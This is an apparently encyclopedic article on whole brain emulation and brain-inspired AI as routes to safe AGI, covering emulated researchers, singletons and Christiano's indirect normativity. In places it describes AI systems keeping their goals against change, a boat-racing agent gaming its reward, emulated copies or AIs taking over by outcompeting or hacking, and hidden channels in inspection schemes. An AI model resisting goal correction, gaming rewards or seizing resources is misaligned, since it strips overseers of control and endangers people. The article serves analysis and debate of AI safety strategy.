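# Emulating or reverse engineering the human brain as a route to safe AI

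## What is the proposal, and what is it an alternative to?

Whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that reproduces the internal processes of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. A person copied this way is called an emulated person, or by many writers an "upload" or "em". Some writers on the risks of AI see emulation, and looser ways of borrowing from the brain, as a route to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They reason that nobody knows how to build a mind with good goals from scratch, but many minds with tolerably good goals already exist. They therefore propose copying some people into software, or working out how human motivation works, and leaving the hard part of AI safety to the resulting minds.

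The usual alternative is direct design, which means making an AI safe by engineering or training its goals, without copying a human mind. Both ideas developed among the same people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the programme of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the time, the institute worked mainly on direct design and had more hope for it, but the paper also lists "stable brain emulations" as research worth starting and says that one route to safe AI may begin there.

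### Seed AI and its first goals

The worry behind both approaches grew out of the idea that AI would become powerful by improving itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. A seed AI is an initial AI that can improve its own design in this way, so its starting goals shape what it becomes. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky and says that the starting conditions are the key to a successful takeoff.

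*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent very fast and then holds, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky thought this the most likely course of events, but he also thought designers should plan for it as a safety margin. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume that few drivers will come, while someone calculating its strength should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. By the same logic, a designer of safe AI should plan for a takeoff of weeks or hours, with no chance to shut down a faulty first version, and must therefore "Get it right the first time".

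An older term for an AI that meets the requirement is "friendly AI", meaning a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not, even if it bears no one ill will. It may pursue an unrelated goal that uses the scarce resources people need to survive.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard explanation of why a mind much cleverer than its makers might not notice that its goals were bad and correct them. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can serve more or less any final goal, so greater skill does not by itself bring better goals. An agent also has a reason to keep its current goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants them. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill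 that he knows would make him want to.

The argument is good for a certain kind of idealised agent and weaker elsewhere. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list the conditions under which a formal version holds:

- the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function (the formula that scores outcomes for it);
- it can predict how changing itself will change what it later does;
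- the utility function does not itself endorse such changes.

Several standard kinds of reinforcement learning agent, which is software that learns by trial and error from a reward signal, fail at least one of the conditions, and people probably do too. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. An emulated person would inherit this tendency. Value drift, a gradual and unchosen change in what a mind or a society cares about, is a standing problem for the whole proposal. The classic seed AI has roughly the opposite problem, because it keeps whatever goals it started with, including any mistakes in them.

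### Four ways for direct design to be infeasible

People usually propose emulating or reverse engineering the brain because they think designing safe AI directly will not work, or will not work in time. That belief can mean at least four things, and a human-derived mind would address some of them much better than others.

One claim is that nobody can write human values down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue for it in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by imagining an all-powerful genie that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, literally and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie may fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. If told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that may be easier than giving them what they want now. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty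 Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, approaches the question through impossibility theorems, which ethicists have proved for cases where several independent objectives cannot be reduced to one another. He concludes that an AGI should not have a utility function.

All this counts heavily against an AI with a fixed list of values, but much less against one that learns its values. Yudkowsky had already distinguished three problems: the content of good goals, the machinery by which an AI would acquire them, and the structure that would make it want to. He thought the content was the smallest problem. Copying a person still helps most with the content, because an emulated person has human values without anyone having specified them. Bostrom counts such inheritance from a human template as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. He adds that the values could easily be corrupted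 during the copying, or later as the mind is run and enhanced.

A different complaint concerns verification, since a design might be safe without its makers being able to show it. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that, because software runs on nearly deterministic chips, programmers might obtain strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even through a million successive changes to its own code. Copying a brain largely gives up that hope from the start. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, likened the brain's organisation to spaghetti code, software so tangled that nobody can safely alter it. Instead of proof, she offered the argument that people are "relatively known quantities", whom societies have long experience of predicting and restraining.

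Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much we could ever prove about a directly designed AI. Jilk and co-authors, who favour brain-inspired AI, reply that they expect proofs to be hard to find for any type of AGI. Everitt and colleagues, who report this reply, leave the question open. The 2017 verification result they single out as a breakthrough covered neural networks with 300 units. The reply is therefore plausible, but it shows only that both routes may lack proof. Someone who objects to direct design only because nobody can check the result has little reason to prefer an emulated person.

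Safe AI may be possible but take longer to build than unsafe AI, in which case the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed will finish first. Emulated people on fast hardware might think a hundred or a thousand times faster than their originals, and so do far more safety research in a year. This helps only if emulation arrives before AGI. Emulation could also bring AGI sooner because, as Salamon pointed out, if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster.

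The last and most pessimistic version is that the theory of safe AI is beyond unaided researchers, however long they work. In that case, thinking faster might not help. Everitt and colleagues recount that Toby Walsh, arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, said a dog that thinks faster will still never beat a decent human at chess. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that more than two thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced a consensus on right and wrong. Emulated philosophers running a thousand times faster could do another two thousand years of philosophy in two calendar years, and they might finish as divided as they began. If researchers lack the ability rather than the time, someone would have to improve the emulated minds as well as speed them up. Salamon thought this possible in principle but warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman, and so lose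 the familiarity that made them attractive.

### What survives now that developers train AI

Developers today train large neural networks on data and then adjust the networks' behaviour with feedback, rather than writing a seed and waiting for it to grow. Yudkowsky's book contains a table that sorts assumptions into optimistic and conservative ones. Today's networks fit the optimistic assumption of neural networks that cannot inspect themselves, keep the marks of their training and lack the skill to rewrite their own goals. In that respect, the situation is more favourable than he was prepared to assume. But the table lists human-observable thinking as optimistic and opaque thinking as conservative, and trained networks are also opaque to their makers. Everitt and colleagues call it "infamously hard" to understand exactly what a deep network has learned.

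The worry about goals still applies to trained systems, because they pursue what their training rewarded, which may differ from what their developers meant. In one case from the same review, a program learning to race a boat found that it scored better by going in circles and crashing into obstacles than by winning. The worry about self-improvement also remains, but in a different form. Everitt and colleagues relay Eric Drexler's suggestion that AI tools might take over more and more of AI research until the process as a whole exceeds human ability, without any single agent rewriting itself. The idea of one decisive moment has weakened, because developers can retrain a faulty system and try again for as long as it is neither able nor inclined to stop them. Calling direct design "infeasible" therefore no longer has to mean that a system is impossible to write correctly on the first attempt.

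### Simulation, emulation and brain-like AI

Training also produces software that imitates people, so the distinction between simulation and emulation matters more than it did in 2001. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal dynamics. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot trained on one woman's letters would be a simulation of her. It might answer as she would on any subject the letters cover, but its construction gives no reason to expect that it would still do so after a thousand years of thought or once it held great power. The safety argument depends on how she would behave under those conditions. An emulation would at least reproduce the processes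 behind her answers, although the conditions could still change her, as they might change anyone.

Zanichelli and colleagues also say what the least acceptable emulation must contain:

- approximately all of the brain's neurons, where a "whole" brain means at least 95% of them across 95% of its volume;
- an accurate connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them, detailed enough to show single synapses;
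- the diversity of cell types;
- neurons modelled at least as points, meaning single units without internal shape;
- activity on the timescale at which real neurons fire.

This is a specification for neuroscientists, and meeting it would not settle whether the emulation had preserved a person. Salamon's definition instead requires a copy of a specific individual so exact that it has that individual's behaviour and goals. The safety proposal depends on such a copy. Nobody knows whether meeting the technical minimum would produce one, and the field is a long way from finding out. According to the report, neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate the brains of fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

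Brain research might also produce two things short of an emulation of a whole person. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some of the brain's powerful mechanisms, perhaps those for learning or planning, without the rest of the individual. Brain-like AI, also called neuromorphic AI, uses principles taken from the brain without copying any individual. Jilk and co-authors defend brain-like AI as a safe option in its own right, arguing that long knowledge of human drives would help developers anticipate dangers and plan the system's upbringing. Everitt and colleagues note, however, that it may lack the safeguards that an exact copy of a human brain would have. Both products are hard to separate from emulation in practice. The main inputs to emulation are better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon conceded that all three also speed up brain-like AI.

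### Three forms of the proposal

The literature contains three proposals that go under much the same description:

1. Emulated people do the research: real individuals, running as software, work out how to make AI safe or how to keep unsafe AI from appearing.
2. Hypothetical emulated people appear inside an AI's goal definition: the AI's instructions are to do whatever certain people would decide if someone emulated them and gave them ample time to think.
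3. Researchers reverse engineer human motives, meaning the brain mechanisms behind such things as compassion, and build them into an AI that is otherwise artificial.

Running emulated people as researchers requires the most technology, since somebody must scan brains and make the copies work, but the least theory beforehand. Putting hypothetical people into a goal definition may require no running emulation, only a description precise enough for an AI to reason about. This is a case of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure that would determine the right goals instead of listing them. A forerunner is the 2010 suggestion by Yudkowsky and colleagues to program an AI to do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. Reverse engineering motives falls somewhere between the other two in its requirements. Everitt and colleagues describe a modest version by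 Sarma and Hay, who would start with the values humans share with other mammals and let machine learning infer the details from human behaviour.

Of the three plans, only running emulated researchers postpones the engineering of an AI's goals. The other two are closer to designing an AI directly using human material, because each still requires someone to build an AI that reliably pursues what the definition or the borrowed circuitry specifies. Emulated researchers may eventually face the same task. Salamon did not consider a world of emulated people a stable end state, because they would go on to build AGI themselves unless research somehow stopped for good. She recommended emulation as a better position from which to attempt it.

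## How would emulated people solve the problem themselves?

In this plan, a project copies people it trusts into software and runs many copies at once, each far faster than a biological brain. The copies then develop a theory of how to build an AI with good goals. Meanwhile, the project uses its lead over everyone else to keep unsafe AI from appearing before the theory is ready.

The copies would face the same problem that human researchers face now, and the proposal is a bet that they would be more likely to solve it in time.

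Salamon argues in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, before the technology exists, a project could use existing psychology to choose candidates for emulation and design the institutions they would live under. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin imagines a candidate who prepares for years by studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who is comfortable knowing that many copies of him will exist and will often be restarted.

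Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, writes that a project could save an emulated person's state regularly, find the moment when she was most productive, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. Once the copy had finished, the project would delete it and give the hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. He adds that a project could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and make the next round of copies from those that had learned best.

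This only works with people who accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations with that attitude a superorganism, and he thinks some people already hold views that would support the attitude. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer that you die. The question concerned a person's successor, as he notes, but a deleted copy would leave behind only sibling copies that had not lived through her last hour.

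### The 2010 debate

In 2010 an essay on the forum LessWrong urged readers, who mostly favoured designing AI directly, to hedge their bets by working on emulation first. The author reasoned that the world already has many fairly stable and sane minds, so people need only make those minds improve faster. Emulated scientists would design better computers and run faster on them, starting their own intelligence explosion. The author expected it to be slower than one started by a purpose-built AI, which would leave more chance of stopping it if it went wrong. Emulation would also provide much of what people hoped to get from friendly AI, such as immortality and the settlement of the galaxy, so they could wait for the rest.

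The essay proposed emulating a thousand people to guard against bad copies, so that the decent majority could restrain the others. The author added that ordinary people would understand the danger of an emulated sociopath much more easily than the danger of a badly specified goal. But the author conceded that a cruel human mind in charge might cause more suffering than an indifferent AI would.

Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of direct design, wrote in the comments that the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, both at least wistfully wished that emulation would come first. He reasoned that possible minds vary enormously, and that if the first people to build a self-improving AI do not know what they are doing, everyone dies.

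Wishing for one invention to arrive before another is different from having a good way to bring that about, and Carl Shulman pressed the distinction in the same thread. He reported that people at both institutes thought emulation first would probably be better, though further analysis might overturn the view. Whether an extra year of work or an extra donation should go to emulation seemed to him much less clear. The theory of safe AI might be something nobody can rush at the last minute, in which case it needs the early money. Or the laws and institutions for governing emulated people might take decades of political groundwork. He also asked which technology would arrive with less warning, since fewer people prepare for surprises and the far-sighted can therefore do more good there. That consideration favours work on AI. Emulation needs years of visible preparation in scanning and modelling,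 while an AI breakthrough might come out of a single idea. (He also raised the worry that brain research would speed up AI.)

Another commenter made the same point, arguing that an extra dollar would do more for friendly AI because very few people were working on it, while quite a few were already working on emulation. The numbers have changed since, but the form of the argument still holds. Someone can prefer that emulation come first and still have good reason to fund something else.

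The preference for emulation was widely shared among people who had thought about it. Salamon reports that in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority believed emulation would be a safer route to AGI. This is weak evidence, because the participants had chosen to attend and the poll doesn't show their reasons.

### Why emulation is an unstable stage

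In a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011, which MIRI (2014) later released as a recording and transcript, Salamon argued that a world of emulated people would not be a stable end state. Emulated people could build AGI, and they could also change themselves. Evolution improved the brain by trying variations, even though the brain is tangled, and Salamon saw no reason why people could not do the same. Once they found a change that worked, they could immediately copy it to every available machine. Copies of a single person might take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. If many groups competed for long enough, employers might find ways to engineer job skills without the human traits that normally come with them.

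Salamon thought the present world was unstable too, so none of this counts against emulation in particular. If business continues as usual, humanity can go extinct, fall under permanent totalitarian rule, or go through an intelligence explosion that people may or may not control. She treated all of these outcomes as irreversible. The question is then whether a period of emulation makes a controlled explosion more likely, and she thought it probably did.

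Some of her reasons were social. Emulated people might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future. They would also have lived through one radical technological change and might take warnings about the next more seriously. These are guesses about psychology, and it is just as plausible that people who had survived one upheaval unharmed would be overconfident about another.

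Her point about computers is stronger. She quoted Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke works because computers get faster while human brains do not. Trial and error on a large machine therefore keeps getting faster relative to thought, and people can build things that they understand less and less. Emulated people would speed up along with their computers. To them, the machines would seem to stop improving, and an experimental AI program would stay slow enough to keep track of. Her abstract adds that, with so much more thinking available per unit of computing power, researchers would have reason to rely on deep theory where they would otherwise use brute force.

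### What a four-year lead would buy

The best-known number in the argument comes from the same talk. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. Suppose the leading project in emulation has a similar lead, and that its emulated researchers run a thousand times faster than biological people. The time they experience is the length of the lead multiplied by their speed:

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

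Salamon also mentions a hundredfold speed-up, which would give them 400 years. Bostrom later assumed a lead of only six months and a speed-up of 100,000 times, and calculated that they would get 50,000 years.

The multiplication is trivial, and everything depends on what goes into it. Salamon stated one condition openly, that there would have to be a lot of hardware. If running one emulated person at normal speed takes one unit of computing power, then running *n* people at *s* times normal speed takes roughly *n* × *s* units. A project with a thousand units has to choose how to spend them:

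| People | Speed | Subjective years each, over four years | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 10× | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1× | 4 | 4,000 |

The total never changes. A single hermit could think for four thousand years without a colleague, or a research institute of a hundred people could work together for about the length of a career. To give all hundred of them four thousand years each, the project would need a hundred thousand units. Any computing power that they used for experiments would have to come out of the same stock. So the phrase "four thousand years" describes a well-equipped project some time after the first success, when the first copy may have needed most of the machines available. (Whether anyone could run a brain at such speeds is a matter for a later section.)

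The calculation also assumes that the research is limited by how fast people can think. At a thousandfold speed, an hour-long computation would feel like six weeks to the emulated people, and a month spent training an experimental neural network would feel like 83 years. Salamon counted slow computers as a safety benefit. They do make it easier to supervise a dangerous program, but they would also severely slow any research that depends on experiments. They would hardly affect a mathematician working on proofs, and in 2011 many people expected the solution to be a mathematical theory, so the example made sense at the time. Much safety research now consists of training networks and examining the results, and for that work the useful figure is somewhere between 4 and 4,000 years.

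Turchin is much less optimistic about speed. Citing his own earlier work, he claims that running a human emulation a thousand times faster would improve its performance by a factor of roughly log(1,000). He does not say which logarithm he means, but with the natural logarithm the factor is about seven, so a four-year lead would be worth about 28 years of ordinary progress. The draft has no data to support this, but as with Walsh's dog, extra speed may not supply a missing idea, and copies of the same person would probably tend to get stuck in the same places.

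The researchers' values could also drift a lot over four thousand subjective years. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved original, whose loyalties the project has tested. This would keep the researchers' values fixed, but it would also erase what they had learned. If each copy worked for ten years, the research would take four hundred copies in succession, and each would have to learn the subject from its predecessors' notes. A project could save a new starting point after each advance, as Shulman suggests for learning a job, but it would then also save any changes in the researchers' values that had come with the learning.

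Finally, the leading project has to keep its lead. An emulated person is a file, so a rival could catch up by stealing it. In Salamon's own example, the Soviet Union caught up partly by using plans its spies had taken from the American project. The leader must also forgo the fortune it could make by selling its emulated people's labour, because the sales would show everyone else that emulation is possible. Being ahead of other emulation projects also doesn't guarantee being ahead of AI developers. A competitor might be four years behind in scanning brains but six months away from building an AGI by other means.

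### Bostrom's three reasons

A project that began with emulation might be safer than one that began with AI, even if it failed to turn its lead into thousands of years of research. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the three benefits of emulation that Bostrom considers. He calls them putative advantages and finds a problem with each.

The first is that people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's. Bostrom accepts this for an unmodified emulation. He doubts that it would still hold once someone started to enhance the emulation, and he thinks competent designers could make an AI whose behaviour under modification was easier to predict. These objections matter for the research plan only if the emulated people have to become cleverer. If speed and numbers are enough, they can leave their brains unmodified and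 the advantage remains.

Bostrom is more critical of the second claim, that emulated people would inherit human motives. Reproducing a person's motives may require a more exact copy than reproducing their job skills, and even a perfect copy would be human, and so capable of selfishness and cruelty. A project would presumably choose exceptionally good people, but it would then make them far more powerful, put them in an alien situation and give them a chance to rule the world. Their past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would act then. Bostrom accepts that such a mind would be more likely to have recognisably human aims than an AI that cared only about calculating the digits of pi. He says that how reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature.

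Third, emulation might lead to a slower takeoff, giving people more time to react. Emulating a brain is probably an inefficient way to use a computer, so the first emulations would have less spare hardware to spread onto. They would also become faster and more numerous without becoming deeper thinkers. Bostrom does not find this clear either, and the reading guide adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. That could happen because a nearly finished emulation may be useless, while a finished one could do an adult's job on its first day.

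This third reason is also in some tension with the lead-time argument. The research plan depends on emulated people thinking much faster than the outside world, so that centuries of thought fit into a few years, but a slow takeoff requires that the world not be transformed in those years. Perhaps a small secret team could think quickly while society carried on as usual, but that is less likely if emulated workers join the open economy. Shulman mentions economic models in which output doubles every few weeks or faster once emulated workers become common.

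Bostrom's larger objection is that mature AI would be the more powerful technology, so people who survived the arrival of emulation would still have to survive the arrival of AI. Write *E* for the chance that the first transition ends in catastrophe, *B* for the chance that AI does so afterwards, and *A* for the chance that AI does so if it comes first. Emulation first is the safer order only when

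*E* + (1 − *E*) × *B* < *A*

If, for illustration, AI first carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and the arrival of emulation carries 20%, then emulation first is safer as long as the emulated people can bring the later risk below 37.5%. If AI first carries only a 15% chance, emulation first is more dangerous even if they remove the later risk entirely. Bostrom thinks *B* is probably lower than *A*, partly because of the extra research time and partly because fast, numerous emulated people would be less outmatched by an AI. He still finds the total very unclear, and concludes that the route should attract only those who are quite pessimistic about biological humans handling AI by themselves. Many of the people making the argument in 2010 were that pessimistic, which explains much of their enthusiasm.

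### The same theory, and more people racing for it

A commenter in the 2010 thread raised what is probably the most damaging objection, that emulated people cannot simply grow into friendly superintelligences. Making them smarter is likely to change what they want, and nobody could prevent that without the theory they were supposed to discover. So they could only work on it faster than we can, and anyone who wanted to build an AI without the theory could work just as fast.

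Suppose that a safe design would take 200 years of research at human speed and an unsafe one 20. If everyone worked a thousand times faster, the safe design would take 73 days and the unsafe one about seven. The careless team would still finish first, before most people knew about the race. Because a uniform speed-up doesn't change the order, the case for emulation has to rest on some reason why it would help careful research more than careless research.

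The lead is one such reason. The careful project expects the theory to take 200 years of work. While it alone has emulated researchers, they can do that work in ten weeks, leaving most of its four-year lead unused. But if the theory takes 10,000 years, rivals will get emulated researchers before the project finishes, and it will then have about a week left.

Salamon's observation about computers gives another reason. If thinking becomes cheap relative to computing, methods that depend on understanding become more competitive with methods that depend on enormous amounts of trial and error. This would tend to help, but careless teams would also have plenty of cheap thinkers, and could use them to find more efficient ways of building an unsafe AI.

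Emulated workers might also reduce the demand for AI, since they would already do much of what businesses would want an AGI for. But an economy full of them would grow much faster and have more to spend on AI research. Emulated workers would also want rest and rights, so employers would have a strong incentive to try to replace them with AI that wanted neither.

### One power with no competitors

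Shulman suggested in the thread that emulated people might remove the race by making it possible to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making power that no rival could challenge. A singleton could hold back AI development everywhere and spend billions of subjective years on a safe design. Shulman thought this might be the most likely route to a good outcome if safe AI is far harder to build than AI in general, or if people cannot learn how to make AI safe without also learning how to build it.

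Shulman (2010), in an Oxford seminar that January titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, described how competition would favour groups of related copies comparable to colonies of social insects. His later paper on superorganisms explains how such groups could police the world. A government would exhaustively test one official's loyalty, then make as many copies of her as it needed, even one inspector for every resident. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before her opinions could shift.

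Rival states could use the same method to trust one another. Two governments that wanted to ban dangerous research would set up inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. The teams would run inside a program whose code both governments could read. They would see everything but could send out only public messages too short to hide a coded message in. Afterwards the governments would restore the inspectors to their saved states, erasing any military secrets they had seen. Each side could then let the other's inspectors in without revealing anything except evidence of cheating. With enough members, the arrangement would amount to a singleton created without anyone conquering the world.

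This design is ingenious, and it addresses a real obstacle, since states often refuse inspections for fear of spying. But it depends on verifying that the inspectors are loyal, that the program has no hidden channel, and that the restoration leaves nothing behind. Shulman acknowledges that the same inspectors could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Before any such power existed, superorganisms would compete with each other and might be unusually willing to fight. He imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but kills 90% of the attacker's own population. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved files, so it might regard the loss as no worse than the deletions of a normal working day.

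Much would therefore depend on the character of the first few people copied. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. In his earlier paper, he recommended careful selection and testing from the start, so that the emulations that formed the singleton would be benevolent.

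Turchin expands the policing role and leaves almost no role for research. He assumes that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe, and wants an emulated person to act as an "AI Nanny", a limited system that watches the world and stops anyone from building one. This gives him a reply to Bostrom's worry about a second transition, because the Nanny is meant to prevent it. He also lists reasons why a human might be bad at the job: people abuse power, grow depressed, resent imprisonment, and mostly do not want to be switched off. He ultimately doubts that emulation will arrive soon enough, and thinks the role is more likely to go to a group of ordinary people equipped with narrow AI, perhaps inside an agency such as the NSA.

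That last suggestion also raises a difficulty for Shulman's answer. A power that could stop unsafe AI everywhere would give biological researchers as much time as they needed, too. If ordinary institutions could enforce such a ban, emulated people would not be needed to enforce it. Emulation would still shorten the time the ban had to last. At a thousandfold speed, emulated people could do four thousand years of theoretical work during a four-year worldwide ban, while biological researchers, working one generation after another, would need the ban to hold for the full four thousand years.

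## Could an AI be told to follow what emulated people would decide?

The plan to use emulated researchers cannot begin until emulation works. Writing hypothetical emulated people into an AI's goal would avoid the wait, because a goal can refer to people who don't exist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined this idea precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012).

Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate solution to the control problem, the problem of keeping a powerful AI doing what its makers want. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously cause a disaster. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. But a precise proposal would let people make precise objections,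 and readers made many.

### The person, the computer and the number

The definition starts with researchers' detailed recordings of a volunteer's brain and behaviour. It then defines H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the recordings, meaning the shortest computer program that reproduces them. Nobody has to find H, because the definition only has to describe a search that would find it in principle, by going through all possible programs in order of length.

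In the hypothetical, the person described by H then sits at a terminal T connected to a computer with unlimited memory and speed. One reader worried that specifying such a computer might be as hard as designing a safe superintelligent adviser. Christiano replied that he needed only a simple machine, and that a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be enough.

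She works at the terminal for as long as she likes and finally enters a number, say between 0 and 1. This number is called U, and the AI's entire goal is to make U as large as possible. It therefore picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E[ U | the AI does *a* ]

where E is the average over everything the AI thinks possible, weighted by probability.

U is the result of a fixed calculation, but it can still depend on what the AI does. With unlimited computing power, the person inside the calculation can simulate the outside world, find the AI in it, and watch how it behaves. Suppose she will enter 0.9 if the AI treats people well and 0.1 if it treats them badly. The AI's own reasoning is then one of the steps in the calculation, and the AI gets the 0.9 by being an AI that treats people well. Christiano hoped that the people inside could use the number to guide the AI in detail, and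 even to make it replace itself with a different sort of agent. Another commenter doubted this, because he expected that no sealed calculation could contain a complete map of the world and thought the process had to include observing the real one.

She might also accidentally write a program that never stops, in which case no number would ever come out. A rule that halts anything running for more than a million years would prevent most such accidents. But she will eventually need to run programs of any length, and then no fixed limit will work. One reader suggested also giving her an imaginary device that can determine in advance whether a program will ever stop. This would make U harder for the AI to reason about, though he thought not by much.

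Choosing the shortest program that fits the data causes deeper problems, which Christiano (2011) had raised a few months earlier in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the laws of physics are short enough, the shortest program that reproduces the recordings may describe the entire universe, leaving no separate model of the volunteer to place at a different computer. Or a being with far greater resources might be simulating the volunteer and altering her surroundings, which would let it control the experiment's results without her noticing. Christiano thought adjusting the definition might fix individual problems, but he saw no ready fix for all of them.

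Others have objected that minds are fragile, so a small error in H would ruin it. Christiano answered that fragility helps, because if a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule it out. This is convincing for the situations the recordings cover. But the definition relies on how she would behave after centuries with an unlimited computer, and no recording covers that.

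### Why the AI need not run the calculation

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. Number theorists can still estimate that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers up to that limit is prime, because they have a theorem about how primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

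An AI could learn about U in a similar way. We can't compute U either, but we can be fairly sure she would enter a low number if the AI tortured people. Christiano argued that an AI able to reason as well as we do could reach the same conclusion and act on it.

The AI only has to form beliefs about what the imagined researchers would say, so a project could give the goal to a seed AI running on weak hardware, long before anyone could emulate a brain. One reader called the scheme superficial and baroque, like tackling global warming by building a city on the Moon devoted to the problem, but he mistakenly assumed that the project would need enough computing power to run the researchers. Another reader accepted in principle that it would not, but thought practice might differ. If an AI found that it could not predict U well enough by reasoning, it might try to run the calculation and "eat the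 universe" for the computing power.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

The emulated person has to reach a good answer, and readers doubted that she would. One asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone's cancer. He might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an emulation would feel the same way. Designers couldn't simply cut resentment and boredom out of her brain, and if they provided entertainment, she might prefer it to the work.

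Christiano replied that she would not have to stay alone in a box. With unlimited computing, she would probably soon make herself a very pleasant place to live. She could also create colleagues, who might be copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people she reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. Together they would form a research community with no deadline.

He conceded that her values might change in other ways. For example, she would soon notice the infinitely powerful computer and realise that she was hypothetical, which might well change her view of how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter suggested that, after thinking about morality for long enough, the inhabitants might conclude that they should be selfish. They would then tell the AI to look after them instead of us.

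Pleasant surroundings did not satisfy the critic who had imagined the kidnapping. The emulated person's early choices about her environment would affect all her later choices, so a small difference at the start might lead to a very different U. Designing a whole world for herself might change her as much as an untested psychedelic drug. She might also make an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the question for ever. Someone else pointed out that she would have to keep her own values steady while creating other people and organising a society that kept theirs steady, which he thought far too much for one person. The saved checkpoints that Shulman proposed for real emulated workers might help, but she would have to set them up herself and decide when a later version of her had gone wrong.

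Her colleagues and tools would also raise the original problem of unfriendly AI, because a brute-force search for a useful program may find a clever and hostile one. Any AI she wrote would have unlimited computing power from the start, so it might outwit her without warning. Her search for colleagues could also be terrible in itself, since a search through simulated worlds would include worlds full of suffering. One commenter thought that no moral person would run it. The plan therefore assumes that the inhabitants would learn how to build a safe AI before they accidentally built an unsafe one, or would find that they could do without AI.

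The emulated people inside the definition would at least have no competitors unless they created them, whereas real emulated researchers could lose the race to a careless team. They could spend ten thousand years on a safe theory without delaying the outside world. This is a real advantage over the research plan, and perhaps the best feature of Christiano's proposal. But it depends on the first inhabitant being patient and careful from her first hour, because nobody outside can step in to correct her. Another participant concluded that the designers should worry less about the details of her world and more about safeguards, especially ones that encourage good research habits and keep dangerous AI from appearing inside it.

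It is also unclear how clever she would need to be. One reader wrote that a village fool would fail and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not.

### Choices hidden in the set-up

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the project would settle moral questions through choices that appear technical. One example is whether the model of the volunteer should get hungry. A reason to leave hunger out is that hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly. But our sympathy for people who suffer may depend on our being able to suffer ourselves. The post argues that many such choices could affect what a mind concludes over hundreds of years, as could the choice of how long to run it.

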